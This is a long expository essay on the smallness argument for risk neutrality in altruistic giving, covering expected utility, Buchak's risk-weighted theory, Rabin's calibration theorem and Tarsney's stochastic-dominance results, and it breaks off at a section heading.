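# The smallness argument for altruistic risk neutrality, and why it fails for civilization-scale bets

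## The argument and the ideas it uses

The smallness argument, from ethics and decision theory, is that someone who wants to do good should nearly always choose the act that does the most good on average, even if she is averse to risk in how well the world as a whole turns out. This is because the effect of anything she does is tiny compared with both the total value in the world and her uncertainty about that total. Informal versions have circulated since at least 2012 in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Philosophers and economists later worked out the mathematics.

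Consider a donor who can fund one of two grants. The first will prevent two deaths for certain. The second has a 1-in-10 chance of preventing thirty deaths and otherwise achieves nothing. Real donors face milder versions of this choice. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for cost-effective charities, describes the grants in its *All Grants Fund* (2025) as often less certain but, taken together, the best use of extra money, and it sends donors who want more certainty to a separate fund for its top charities. Many take the safe side. Jack Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, reports from work as a donation adviser that donors often keep their wealth in a single company's stock and then give it only to the most heavily evidenced organisations. (Lewars runs a fund of the riskier kind, so the complaint is not disinterested.)

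Many people think the donor should choose the risky grant because it prevents three deaths on average, while the safe one prevents two. The thirtieth person saved matters as much as the first. Preferring the safe grant can seem to serve the donor's own wish to be sure of having achieved something, which doesn't help the people who might have lived.

This reasoning is incomplete. Suppose the donor cares only about saving lives, always prefers to save more, and counts every life equally. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that the standard axioms of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, still require her only to maximize the average of some increasing function of the number of lives saved, not the average number itself. The function may curve as sharply as she likes, so she could even prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of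 saving a thousand without violating the axioms. Ruling out such preferences takes a further argument, and the smallness argument is one candidate.

### Expected value and the kinds of caution

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. An even chance of 50 or 150 units of value has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 = 100. A risk-neutral person ranks gambles by expected value alone, so she is indifferent between this gamble and 100 units for certain. A risk-averse person prefers the certain 100, and would even accept slightly less than 100 for certain over the gamble.

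She may be risk-averse because she has a concave valuation of total value, meaning that she ranks gambles by the expectation of a function u that rises ever more slowly as the total grows. If u is the square root, the gamble between 50 and 150 is worth only about 93 certain units to her. Relative risk aversion measures how sharply u bends. At a total of w it equals −w × u″(w) / u′(w), the proportional rate at which the slope of u falls, multiplied by the total. It is 0 for a straight line, ½ for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. The same gamble is worth about 87 certain units at a relative risk aversion of 1, 75 at 2 and about 67 at 3.

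Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows for caution of another sort. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, takes the example of a day at the beach that may have a utility of 2, 3 or 6, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 4. One can reach that figure by climbing up from the worst outcome: 2 for certain, then 1 more with probability 0.8, then 3 more with probability 0.4. REU climbs the same steps, but a risk function r first transforms each probability. If r squares them, 0.8 shrinks to 0.64 and 0.4 to 0.16, and the day is worth 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12. In general, with the outcomes x₁, x₂, … in order from worst to best,

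REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum starts at the second outcome. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which r leaves probabilities as they are. Buchak holds that rationality permits other risk functions too, including those that give the better outcomes less weight than their probability.

An REU maximizer who squares probabilities and has a linear u values an even chance of 50 or 150 at 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 75. A person with a concave u and a relative risk aversion of 2 gives it the same value, so nobody could tell the two apart by this gamble. If 10,000 units are added to both outcomes, the person with the concave u would give up only about a quarter of a unit to avoid the risk, down from 25, because u is nearly straight between 10,050 and 10,150. The REU maximizer would still give up 25, because her caution depends on the probabilities,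 which the added units don't change.

People also say "risk aversion" when they mean diminishing returns to money, which is a fact about what money can buy rather than an attitude to risk. Robert Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, compares the same odds at two scales. Offered $1 million for certain or a 10% chance of $15 million, to be given away, Wiblin would take the gamble, because even the larger sum, spread over some years, would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields in question. Offered $1 billion or a 10% chance of $15 billion, Wiblin leans towards the certain billion, because the larger sum would multiply those fields' resources between two and five times and much of it would go to mediocre projects. (The piece corrects Wiblin's earlier description of the second gamble as the "totally rational" choice.) Someone risk-neutral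 about lives could make both choices, because she would maximize the expected number of lives saved rather than dollars, and would find that the fifteenth billion saves fewer lives than the first.

The three often appear together in discussions of giving, but an argument against one may leave the others unaffected. For example, *Risk aversion*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, recommends that altruists be close to risk-neutral about money because returns to altruistic spending fall much more slowly than the personal benefit of wealth. It treats aversion to risk in what one ultimately values as a separate question, to which Buchak's theory might still be relevant. The smallness argument is meant to address that question.

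### The four premises

Let W be the value of everything the altruist's choice leaves untouched, and X the value her act adds, which may be negative. The world ends up with a total value of W + X. The argument then runs:

1. What matters is total value, W + X.
2. X is small relative to W, and relative to the altruist's uncertainty about W.
3. X is independent of W: to learn how the rest of the world turned out would tell her nothing about how her act turned out.
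4. X adds to W. The act does not multiply the value of the rest of the world or destroy it.

Therefore the altruist should rank her acts almost by the expected value of X.

Suppose the donor has a concave valuation with a relative risk aversion of 2, and that the rest of the world contains as much value as a million saved lives, which is far too low. The risky grant, with its one-in-ten chance of saving thirty people, is then worth about 2.9999 certain lives to her. The safe grant is worth two, so her risk aversion has almost no effect on this choice.

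A million lives' worth of *certain* background value makes no difference to the choice of an REU maximizer who squares probabilities. She values the risky grant at 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 lives and refuses it, exactly as she would in an empty world. This is why the second premise mentions uncertainty as well as size. If she does not know what W is, her grant slightly shifts an already wide spread of possible totals, and she has to judge the whole spread. With enough uncertainty of the right shape, the risky grant stochastically dominates the safe one, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value and a higher chance of reaching some level. REU maximizers, like nearly everyone else in decision theory, accept that one should never choose a dominated option. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) contains a general theorem that, for every bounded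 gamble with a positive average, some level of background risk makes accepting the gamble the dominant option.

The argument is attractive partly because a risk-averse person can accept it without giving up her view of risk or settling the long dispute over whether rational people may be risk-averse about value. But this also means that the argument doesn't refute her risk aversion, which still applies in full wherever one of the premises fails.

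None of the four premises is obviously true, and the sections below test each one. The first rules out a common way of thinking about charity. A donor who wants to be confident that *her* gift did some good is evaluating X alone, so there is no larger total compared with which X is small. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this attitude difference-making risk aversion and argue that it conflicts with benevolence.

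In the second premise, X is an amount of value, so it already accounts for any diminishing returns to the donor's money. A gift may be enormous compared with the receiving charity's budget and still be negligible compared with the value of the world.

The third and fourth premises come from Tarsney's formal model of background uncertainty (uncertainty about W). His simplest illustration is a young woman who chooses a fund for her retirement account and cares only about her net worth at 65. Her net worth then will be the value of her shares in the fund plus the value of everything else she owns, and in the model the second amount is independent of which fund she picks and how it performs. Buchak describes a case where independence fails. One charity provides vitamins that work against a disease that may be present in the population, while another provides vitamins that improve the lives of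 people who are already healthy. The first charity's vitamins do good only if the disease is present, which is also when the world is worse. A grant to that charity is therefore a kind of insurance, which gives a risk-avoidant donor a reason to prefer it, however small the grant is.

The fourth premise, additivity, excludes acts whose effect depends on how much there was to affect. An act that might end civilization is of this kind, because it would remove whatever civilization would have been worth, which is a great deal if the future would have gone well and much less if it would have gone badly. One can always define X as the difference between the world with the act and the world without it, but here that makes X depend on W, so the third premise fails along with the fourth. If the future makes up most of the world's value, the second premise fails too.

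### Shulman and Tomasik

The early statements of the argument are less general than this, and they are mostly about money. Carl Shulman's *Salary or startup?* (2012), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is about Sam, a software engineer at Google who is tempted to found a company. Shulman uses a study by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward of thousands of American startups with venture capital behind them. The founders' stake came to $9.2 million per company on average, but in two thirds of the companies it ended up worth less than $1 million. Hall and Woodward also calculated what certain sum would be as good as this gamble for people who differ in relative risk aversion:

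| Relative risk aversion | Certain sum as good as the founders' gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | $9.2 million |
| 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $0.9 million |
| 3 | $0.6 million |

If Sam wants the money for himself, he belongs somewhere in the lower rows, and the startup may be no better than his salary. If he means to give it away, Shulman argues, he belongs near the top, because his tenth donation can vaccinate another child, whereas a tenth pair of shoes would do him little good. So he can often treat a gift of $1,000 as no better than a 1-in-10 chance of giving $10,000, as long as his donations don't become huge relative to the cause. He could take the risk with his donations and keep his own spending as safe as before, for instance by pledging half of any proceeds above $10 million.

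That proviso is an early version of the second premise, but Shulman measures smallness against a cause's funding rather than the value of the world. Shulman therefore makes only the weaker claim that the returns to Sam's giving are nearly constant. Someone whose valuation of total value is concave could accept that claim and still ask why she should gamble with children's lives. Shulman's article also has no counterpart to the third premise, even though startups tend to do well or badly together.

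In *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?*, Brian Tomasik (2013) also starts from the idea that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, whatever the donor feels about it. He concludes that altruists can take riskier careers than other people and should give everything to the single charity with the highest expected value. But he limits this to large charities that can absorb more money. For example, Vegan Outreach, with a budget of about $1 million a year, could probably use a few hundred thousand dollars more at a nearly constant rate of return.

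Tomasik advises donors to small start-up charities to be risk-averse instead. The first donations determine whether the project exists, and the first few employees may be far better than those who come later. If only a few funders are willing to pay, each should make sure the money is available when the charity needs it. This matters less with many possible funders, because at least one of them will probably do well financially. Donors can also learn by spreading money over several young projects and watching which succeed. Very large sums are also hard to spend well. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million, rather than the 1,000 times that constant returns would imply.

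All of these are exceptions to risk neutrality about dollars. They leave open whether the donor should be neutral about the good her dollars do, since even a start-up charity's whole budget is tiny compared with the total. Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013) raises a more serious difficulty. It rejects the inference from smallness to risk neutrality for ordinary investments because donors tend to gain and lose money at the same time. Tomasik discussed this point in his essay but doubted that the effect was large. His essay also considers two altruists who are each about to join a startup with a 3% chance of paying $10 million, in a cause where money beyond the first $10 million does much less good. It advises them to join different companies because, if the two ventures are independent, the chance that at least one pays off is almost 6%.

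## Why a curved valuation is almost straight over small stakes

Shulman and Tomasik reasoned from the nearly constant returns to a donor's money. A donor whose valuation u of total value is itself concave needs another reason to be risk-neutral. Part of that reason is that a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval. If a gamble can change total value only slightly, ranking it by u gives almost the same result as ranking it by a straight line.

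### The Arrow–Pratt approximation

Suppose that total value is w for certain and that the altruist faces a gamble X with an average of zero and a variance of σ² (the average of its squared deviations from that average). Near w, a Taylor expansion replaces u by a straight line plus a correction for the bend:

u(w + X) ≈ u(w) + u′(w)X + ½u″(w)X².

When one takes the average, the middle term vanishes, because X averages zero, and the last term becomes ½u″(w)σ². This is negative for a concave u, so it is the amount by which the gamble hurts her. Now let π be the certain loss that she would find exactly as bad. A small certain loss of π lowers u by about u′(w)π, and setting the two reductions equal gives

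π ≈ ½σ² × (−u″(w)/u′(w)).

Economists call π the risk premium. With a relative risk aversion of γ, the last factor is γ/w, so the premium is about ½γσ²/w. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, credit the formula to John Pratt, who published it in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964), and to Kenneth Arrow, who published his version in 1965. A gamble with a positive average is worth roughly that average minus the premium.

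The smallness argument relies on how the expected gain and the premium change with the size of the bet. Multiplying every outcome by t multiplies the average by t and the variance by t², so a bet a tenth as large has a tenth of the expected gain but only about a hundredth of the premium. If u is the logarithm, a bet with an even chance of losing a share s of total value or gaining 1.2 times that share has an expected gain of 0.1s and a premium of about 0.6s². When s is 10%, the expected gain is 1% of total value and the premium is about 0.6%. The premium is only about a sixteenth of the expected gain when s is 1%, and about six millionths of it when s is one millionth.

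The donor choosing between two grants is much nearer the last case, which is why a relative risk aversion of 2 lowered the value of the risky grant by only 0.00008 of a life in a world worth a million lives. In that same world, she would need a relative risk aversion of about 32,000 to prefer saving two lives for certain, whereas the highest value in the table for startup founders was 3. At that level, she would also turn down an even chance of losing 22 lives or saving any number, even a billion.

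That example also shows that "small" in the second premise has to mean small compared with w/γ, the distance over which u bends noticeably. For ordinary values of γ, this is roughly the same as small compared with total value, but if someone's γ is very high, even a modest bet can be too large for the approximation to work.

### Break-even gains for shares of total value

For larger bets one has to go back to u itself. Suppose the altruist has an even chance of losing a share s of total value or gaining a share g. With a logarithmic valuation she is indifferent when (1 − s)(1 + g) = 1, so she needs a gain of

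g = s/(1 − s).

A relative risk aversion of 2 corresponds to u(w) = −1/w. She is then indifferent when 1/(1 − s) + 1/(1 + g) = 2, which gives

g = s/(1 − 2s).

The table shows the gain she needs as a multiple of the loss she risks.

| Share of total value at risk | Logarithm (relative risk aversion 1) | Relative risk aversion 2 | Relative risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
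| 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.49 |
| 50% | 2.00 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

In the top rows the multiple is close to 1 + γs, which is the Arrow–Pratt approximation. Even these bets are enormous. One percent of the people now alive is some 80 million, and an altruist with a relative risk aversion of 2 would accept a coin flip between losing that many lives and saving 2% more than that number.

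The valuations diverge in the bottom row. Someone with a logarithmic valuation will risk any share short of everything if the possible gain is big enough. With a relative risk aversion of 2, and present total value counted as 1, losing half of total value lowers u from −1 to −2, while even an infinite gain could raise it only to 0. No prize therefore makes up for an even chance of losing half. With a relative risk aversion of 3, the limit is a loss of about 29%. So an altruist can consistently be nearly neutral about every grant she will ever make and still refuse to stake the world on a coin toss, a kind of bet discussed in a later section.

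### Rabin's calibration theorem

The figures so far assume a particular formula for u. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Matthew Rabin (2000) proved a result about money that requires only that u be concave. It starts from a bet that many people refuse, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Suppose someone would refuse this bet at any level of wealth, because she maximizes the expectation of a concave function of her final wealth. *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Cox and Sadiraj 2006) gives a proof that one can follow with a pocket calculator.

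1. At any wealth w, her refusal means that winning $110 would raise u by no more than losing $100 would lower it.
2. Since u is concave, each of the 110 dollars she might win is worth at least as much as a further dollar at w + 110, and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most as much as a dollar at w − 100. So 110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100). Over those $210, the value of a dollar has fallen by a factor of at least 10/11.
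3. She would refuse the bet at the next level up too, so the value of a dollar falls by the same factor over the next $210, and over the $210 after that. By the time she is $10,000 richer, a dollar is worth about 1% of what it was.
4. Measure everything in dollars at her present wealth. The first $210 of a prize is worth at most 210, the next at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The sum of the whole infinite series is 210 × 11 = 2,310, so no prize can be worth more than that.
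5. Going down, each dollar is worth at least 11/10 as much with every $210 lost. Eight such steps, or $1,680, cost her at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), which is about 2,402.

The loss outweighs any possible prize, so she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum at all.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, where the person keeps refusing the small bet as she gets richer. A refusal at one level of wealth would show only that u bends somewhere near that level. Rabin's inequalities are tighter than these, and some of his examples assume refusal only over a limited range of wealth. In one, a person refuses the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth below $300,000. It follows that with $290,000 she would refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

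Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano replied to Rabin that an expected utility maximizer with a normal degree of risk aversion would not refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth, because she minds a fixed bet less as she grows richer. The formulas above support this. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a person refuses the $100/$110 bet only while she owns less than $2,200. To refuse it with $290,000, she would need a relative risk aversion of about 260.

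Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, answered by using a smaller range of wealth. Someone who refuses the bet throughout a range of only $20,000 must, at the bottom of the range, refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or winning $10 million. She would not pay even four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of the $10 million. If the range is $30,000, then at the top of it she must refuse a gamble that has 1 chance in 1,700 of costing her $30,000 and otherwise pays a million. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that real people refuse the small bet because of curvature. It doesn't address Palacios-Huerta and Serrano's other point, that a person with moderate relative risk aversion accepts the bet, so the argument doesn't apply to her. The theorem is still the standard criticism. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) calls it the most prominent of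 its kind and derives similarly odd predictions for people whose choices are partly random.

### Objections and extensions

Cox and Sadiraj object that Rabin's theorem is about only one version of expected utility theory, because the axioms don't specify what the prizes are. The proof works if u applies to final wealth, but economists who study auctions usually apply u to income, the change a gamble makes. In that case, a person who refuses the $100/$110 bet at one level of wealth refuses it at every level because her wealth doesn't affect her choice, and step 3 has nothing to chain together. Cox and Sadiraj give an example in which u is a straight line for losses and grows as the 0.9th power of gains above $1. A person with this u wants about $149 before she will risk $100, yet she will sensibly risk $1,680 for $3,412.

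They then prove a second theorem, about people who choose between certain and risky amounts of income. Suppose someone prefers any certain payment above $100 to an even chance of that payment minus $100 or plus $110. If her u for income is concave, she must also prefer $6,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,000 or any sum, however large. With slightly different small bets, the same conclusion holds for cumulative prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. So in their view the problem affects either only the final-wealth version of expected utility or nearly every theory with a concave function of money. They leave open whether anyone has the preferences the second theorem assumes.

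The objection matters less for the smallness argument than it does in economics. An altruist who applies u only to X, the change she makes, can avoid Rabin's conclusion, but only by rejecting the first premise, that total value is what matters. If she accepts that premise, the theorem applies to her, with the value of the world in place of final wealth.

Another way to avoid Rabin's conclusion is to drop his assumption that the chances are known to be even. *Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer 2024) finds that very little follows when a person refuses a bet whose probabilities exist only in her own judgment. If she refuses to risk $100 for $110, she must also refuse bets with at least as large a loss and no better a ratio of gain to loss. For example, she must refuse to risk $1,680 for $1,848, but she may accept the same risk for $1,849. Most charitable bets have subjective probabilities,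 so a donor's refusal of a speculative grant is weak evidence of how her valuation curves, since she may just doubt that the grant will work. But this doesn't help a donor who accepts that the odds are even and still attributes her refusal to curvature. Whitmeyer's result also allows the value of a given sum to vary with the state of the world, which is reasonable for money but hard to make sense of when u is already a function of total value.

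Safra and Segal also extended the theorem beyond expected utility. Near any given gamble, many rival theories behave like expected utility theory with a "local" u specific to that gamble. The u in step 2 might then differ from the u in step 3, but Safra and Segal show that the chain still holds if the local functions vary in a regular way. For instance, it holds if each local function implies no more aversion to a fixed bet at higher wealth, or if the local functions all imply more aversion (or all imply less) as the gamble they belong to gets better. Under such conditions, several well-known theories imply refusals almost as absurd as those under expected utility, with the outcomes shifted by at most the size of the small prize or the odds changed from even to three to one.

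Small stakes don't make REU nearly risk neutral, nor other theories that transform probabilities according to the rank of the outcomes. If r squares probabilities and u is linear, the value of a gamble is the average of the *worse* of two independent draws from it. For an even chance of winning or losing s, the worse draw is a loss three times in four, so the gamble is worth −s/2. Halving the stake halves the risk premium, whereas under expected utility the premium would fall to about a quarter. Eeckhoudt and Laeven derive a general formula for such theories, which adds to the Arrow–Pratt term a second term for the curvature of the probability function. This second term doesn't shrink relative to the expected gain as the bet gets smaller.

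So an REU maximizer can refuse the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth and still be only moderately risk-averse when millions are at stake. Calibration from small bets to large ones therefore doesn't show that her preferences are absurd, and the smallness argument can apply to her only through uncertainty about the rest of the world, as in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*.

### What an altruist is committed to

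The same argument applies when the stakes are lives instead of dollars. Suppose an altruist refuses an even chance of losing 100 lives or saving 110, and explains that each extra life adds less to her valuation of the total. If she would refuse the same bet at every total up to 20,000 lives above the present one, she must also refuse an even chance of losing 3,450 lives or saving ten million. Few people would defend that refusal, and it looks especially bad in someone who claims to care about everyone.

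She could reply that her refusal covers a narrower range. But the world's population grows by more than 20,000 every day, so she would refuse the bet today and might well accept it tomorrow, with the same people at stake and the same odds, only because more children had been born elsewhere. Becoming $20,000 richer can reasonably change a person's attitude to a $100 bet, but it is much harder to think of a reason why the value of saving 110 lives should depend on a similar change in the world's population.

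The theorem therefore rules out one explanation of an altruist's caution about small, favorable bets. It doesn't prove that she should accept them, since she may have another reason to refuse, such as a risk function or a concern for the good that she herself does. The theorem also gives an altruist with a relative risk aversion of 2 no reason to move towards neutrality about large bets. She already accepts the small bet, so Rabin's argument doesn't apply to her and doesn't undermine her refusal to risk half the world for any prize.

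Curved valuations can also be almost straight in population ethics, where no gambling is involved. Variable-value views hold that an extra life adds less value when there are more lives already. Philosophers introduced them partly to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson apply two leading variable-value views to plausible figures for everyone who ever lives. Given one weak further assumption about when adding lives is an improvement, both views come out nearly the same as adding up everyone's welfare, because the population is so large that the diminishing returns hardly show.

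### Kinks, thresholds and sharp bends

The Taylor expansion assumes that u is smooth at w and bends gradually compared with the size of the bet. A concave valuation need not meet either condition. Suppose an altruist counts each life below some total K twice as heavily as each life above it. If the world is exactly at K, she needs a gain of two lives to risk one, and a gain of two million to risk a million. Her premium shrinks only in proportion to the stake, because u has a different slope on each side of K. If the world is further from K than the size of the bet, she is completely risk-neutral.

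Safra and Segal describe a kink that moves with a person's wealth. In their example, which comes from Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, outcomes above the gamble's certainty equivalent count half as much as outcomes below it. At every level of wealth, this person refuses a 50-50 bet that risks $100 to win less than $200, but accepts any 50-50 bet whose prize is more than twice the loss. Refusing the small bets therefore doesn't commit them to absurd refusals of large ones. An altruist with a single fixed valuation of total value can't behave this way, because a kink in a fixed function stays in one place.

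A threshold has a more drastic effect. An altruist might care a great deal whether humanity keeps enough people to recover from a disaster, in addition to caring how many people there are. If the population were ten above that number, even a small bet that risked twenty lives would put all of this extra value at stake. Such a valuation isn't concave either, because just below the threshold the same altruist would take very unfavorable bets for a chance of crossing it.

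A valuation with no kinks or jumps can still bend sharply over a short interval. Whitmeyer's proofs use valuations whose slope changes abruptly, including one that is straight up to a point just below the person's present wealth and almost flat beyond it. The axioms allow such valuations. But if the value of an extra life halved over a band of only 1,000 lives, in a world of eight billion, relative risk aversion inside the band would be about 5.5 million. An altruist who appealed to such a bend would have to explain why the value of an extra life falls so sharply there and nowhere else. She would also have to know that the world is now inside the band, but nobody knows total value to within even a million lives.

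## How uncertainty about the rest of the world removes risk aversion

Small stakes alone don't make an REU maximizer risk-neutral. If r squares probabilities and u is linear, she accepts an even chance of a gain or a loss only if the gain is more than three times the loss, however small both are. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call this already pretty extreme, since she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. If r cubes probabilities, she would refuse to risk the same $100 loss for any prize up to $699.

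These figures leave out the value of everything except the bet, X. An altruist who cares about total value has to apply r to the whole distribution of W + X, where W is the value of the rest of the world. If she is uncertain enough about W, most of her caution about X disappears.

### Gains and losses in the ranking of outcomes

With a linear u, REU is a weighted average in which an outcome's weight depends on its place in the ranking from worst to best. If r squares probabilities, the very worst outcomes count for twice their probability, the middle ones for exactly their probability, and the very best for almost nothing. When the bet stands alone, the loss fills the bottom half of the ranking and the gain fills the top half. The loss therefore counts for 1.5 times its probability and the gain for 0.5 times, so she wants three units of gain for each unit of loss.

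Now suppose W is equally likely to be at either of two levels, which differ by more than the bet's two outcomes do. From worst to best, the four equally likely totals are the low level with the loss, the low level with the gain, the high level with the loss and the high level with the gain. Squaring gives them weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The loss now has a weight of 10/16 and the gain 6/16, so she accepts if the gain is more than 5/3 of the loss. With n equally likely levels spaced this widely, the required ratio of gain to loss is (2n + 1)/(2n − 1), which is about 1.11 for ten levels and 1.01 for a hundred. Her risk function hasn't changed, but where she ends up in the ranking now depends mostly on W, and she may win or lose the bet at each level of W.

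The same thing happens when W varies continuously. Let f be the probability density of W, and let H(w) be the probability that W is at least w. In the REU formula, an infinitesimal step of width dw at level w then contributes r(H(w))dw.

1. A small bet X, independent of W, raises the probability of reaching level w by about f(w) × E[X], where E[X] is the bet's expected value. A gain of x carries the total past w whenever W was less than x below it, which has a probability of about f(w)x, and a loss does the reverse.
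2. The contribution of that step therefore rises by about r′(H(w)) × f(w) × E[X] dw.
3. Adding up the steps gives E[X] times the integral of r′(H(w))f(w). As w goes from the lowest level to the highest, H falls from 1 to 0 at the rate f, so this integral equals the integral of r′(p) from 0 to 1. That is r(1) − r(0) = 1.

To a first approximation, a small bet changes the REU of total value by the bet's expected value, for any smooth risk function. If u is also curved, each step is multiplied by u′(w) and the weights no longer add up to 1. But E[X] still factors out, so she accepts every sufficiently small bet with a positive expected value.

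Her remaining caution is second order, so halving the stake cuts the risk premium to a quarter, as with the Arrow–Pratt premium. When r squares probabilities and W is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the premium is about 0.28 Var(X)/σ. The table shows how much she must stand to gain, per unit she might lose, to accept a 50–50 bet.

| Standard deviation of W, as a multiple of the possible loss | Gain she needs, as a multiple of the loss |
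|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.006 |

The donor who squares probabilities refused the risky grant when she knew what the rest of the world contained. If her uncertainty about it is instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of just 22 lives, she prefers the risky grant to the safe one.

### The Allais choices in a whole life

Thoma and Weisberg use the same effect as an objection to Buchak's theory. Part of the theory's appeal is that it permits a common pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer option A below to B, and C to D. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. Buchak's model assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $1 million and $5 million, and squares probabilities.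 The third column shows that the model yields the common pattern.

| Option | Prize | REU of the option alone | REU with the rest of life uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 10% chance of $5 million | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D | 11% chance of $1 million | 0.012 | −0.079 |

But someone who takes the million still faces an uncertain outcome, because illness, family trouble or a lawsuit may spoil her life. Thoma and Weisberg model the rest of her life as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, a fifth of the utility of the first million. In the last column, B is now better than A, as it is under expected utility theory. They also tried raising probabilities to other powers between 1 and 10, but none restored both preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers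 from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do restore them, but she would then have to believe that the chance of bad luck as bad as losing the million is less than 1 in 10²³.

This reversal is a weaker result than the one an altruist needs. A beat B by only 0.01, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. A person with this background uncertainty would still want 2.77 units of gain for each unit of utility at risk (second row of the earlier table). She remains cautious about large personal gambles because they are large compared with everything else that might happen to her. An altruist's uncertainty about the world is many times wider than the effects of her grant, so the lower rows of the table apply to her.

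A defender of REU could reply that people see the million as a guaranteed improvement on whatever else happens, and apply the theory to that improvement alone. Thoma and Weisberg answer that Buchak's theory doesn't allow this, because its verdicts depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. Equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 have an REU of 5/9. If one merges the two worst outcomes and assigns the result the REU of an even gamble between them (¼), the REU of the whole gamble drops to 4/9. Buchak therefore requires each outcome to include everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg also consider a more permissive view, on which the person decides what each outcome includes. But an altruist who included only the effects of her own grant would be evaluating X alone, which gives up the first premise of the smallness argument.

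### Tarsney's Basic Gamble

The calculation above assumes REU and a smooth risk function, but stochastic dominance gives a more general result. If W + X dominates W, everyone who prefers more value to less and considers only the probabilities of different totals should accept the bet. This includes people whose preferences have the kinks, thresholds and sharp bends that blocked the Taylor expansion in the previous section.

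Tarsney explains the appeal of the principle with two tickets on the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails. The second ticket dominates, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads. Because the coin is fair, we can swap heads and tails on one ticket without changing anything that matters, and then the $2 ticket pays at least as much however the coin lands. The same reasoning applies to an altruist's bet. She may lose it and leave the world worse than if she had refused, but if accepting makes her at least as likely to reach a given total, that total gives her no reason to refuse.

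In Tarsney's Basic Gamble, the choice is between doing nothing and an act with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Taken alone, neither option dominates, because the act has a better chance of saving two lives but doing nothing has a better chance of avoiding a death. We can now add W, the uncertain and independent value of the rest of the world, and choose any level w of total value.

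1. The act lifts the total to w or above if W lies within two lives below w and the gamble succeeds.
2. It drags the total below w if W lies less than one life above w and the gamble fails.
3. Success and failure each have a probability of one half, so the act improves the chance of reaching w whenever W is more likely to be in the two-life interval just below w than in the one-life interval just above it.

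The interval below w is twice as wide as the one above, so the act can lower the chance of reaching w only if the density of W rises steeply there. If the density never changes by more than a factor of two over any distance of three lives, the act improves the chance of reaching every level and therefore dominates.

Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem extends this reasoning to any two acts with finitely many possible payoffs. For every level x, take the probability that the first act by itself yields at least x and subtract the same probability for the second act. If one plots this difference against x, the area above zero is the first act's upside and the area below zero is its downside. The upside minus the downside equals the difference in expected value. The theorem compares their ratio with the steepness of the background:

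if upside/downside > the largest ratio between the densities of W at two points no further apart than the best and worst payoffs, the first act dominates.

If the distribution of W has heavy enough tails, stretching it brings the ratio on the right down towards 1. So with enough uncertainty, any act with a higher expected value dominates. Tarsney gives figures for two distributions whose interquartile range, the width of the middle half, is ten times the range of payoffs. For a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a constant proportion per unit on either side of its peak, the upside has to exceed the downside by about 15%. For a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the figure is about 22%.

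The exact threshold can be even lower than the one the Sufficiency Theorem gives. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of causing one death, a probability p of saving two lives, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. Tarsney assumes a Laplace background with a 95% chance of lying within a range of 1,000 lives, which he considers implausibly narrow for the value of the whole world. The act then dominates doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.25226, compared with about 0.2545 from the Sufficiency Theorem alone. A person who respects dominance can therefore refuse this bet, despite its positive expected value, only if p is between 0.25 and about 0.25226. The gap is much wider when the expected value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, as a later section discusses.

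### How much uncertainty is enough

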